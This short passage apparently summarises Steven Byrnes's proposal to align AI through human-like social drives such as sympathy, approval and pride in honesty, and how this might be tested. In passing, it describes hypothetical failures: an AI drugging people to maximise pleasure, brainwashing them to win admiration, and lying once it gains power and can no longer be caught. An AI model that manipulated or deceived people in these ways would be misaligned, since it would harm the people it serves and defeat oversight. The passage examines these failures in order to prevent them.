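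Sympathy alone would not be enough, because an AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval is supposed to counter this by making the AI proud of being honest and of respecting what people want. But an AI that wanted only admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes hopes to avoid this by making the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, so that it comes to admire honest, clear thinkers and takes pride in being one.

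The AI would also need to direct its sympathy at the right beings. An AI that ignored people the way most people ignore bacteria would be dangerous, and one that cared about teddy bears might spend resources on them that people need. Byrnes suggests using detectors for human faces and speech to trigger the social rewards. If sympathy is too strong, the AI returns to maximising pleasure, and if it is too weak, it has no effect. Byrnes does not know how strong it should be.

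This plan depends on a human-like mechanism for producing motives, so evidence that language models share people's concepts or match their brain activity does little to show whether it would work. Neuroscience could show whether Byrnes has correctly described human social drives. Experiments with simpler artificial agents could then test whether similar rewards make the agents honest and keep them honest, including when one gains power over the others and they can no longer catch it lying.
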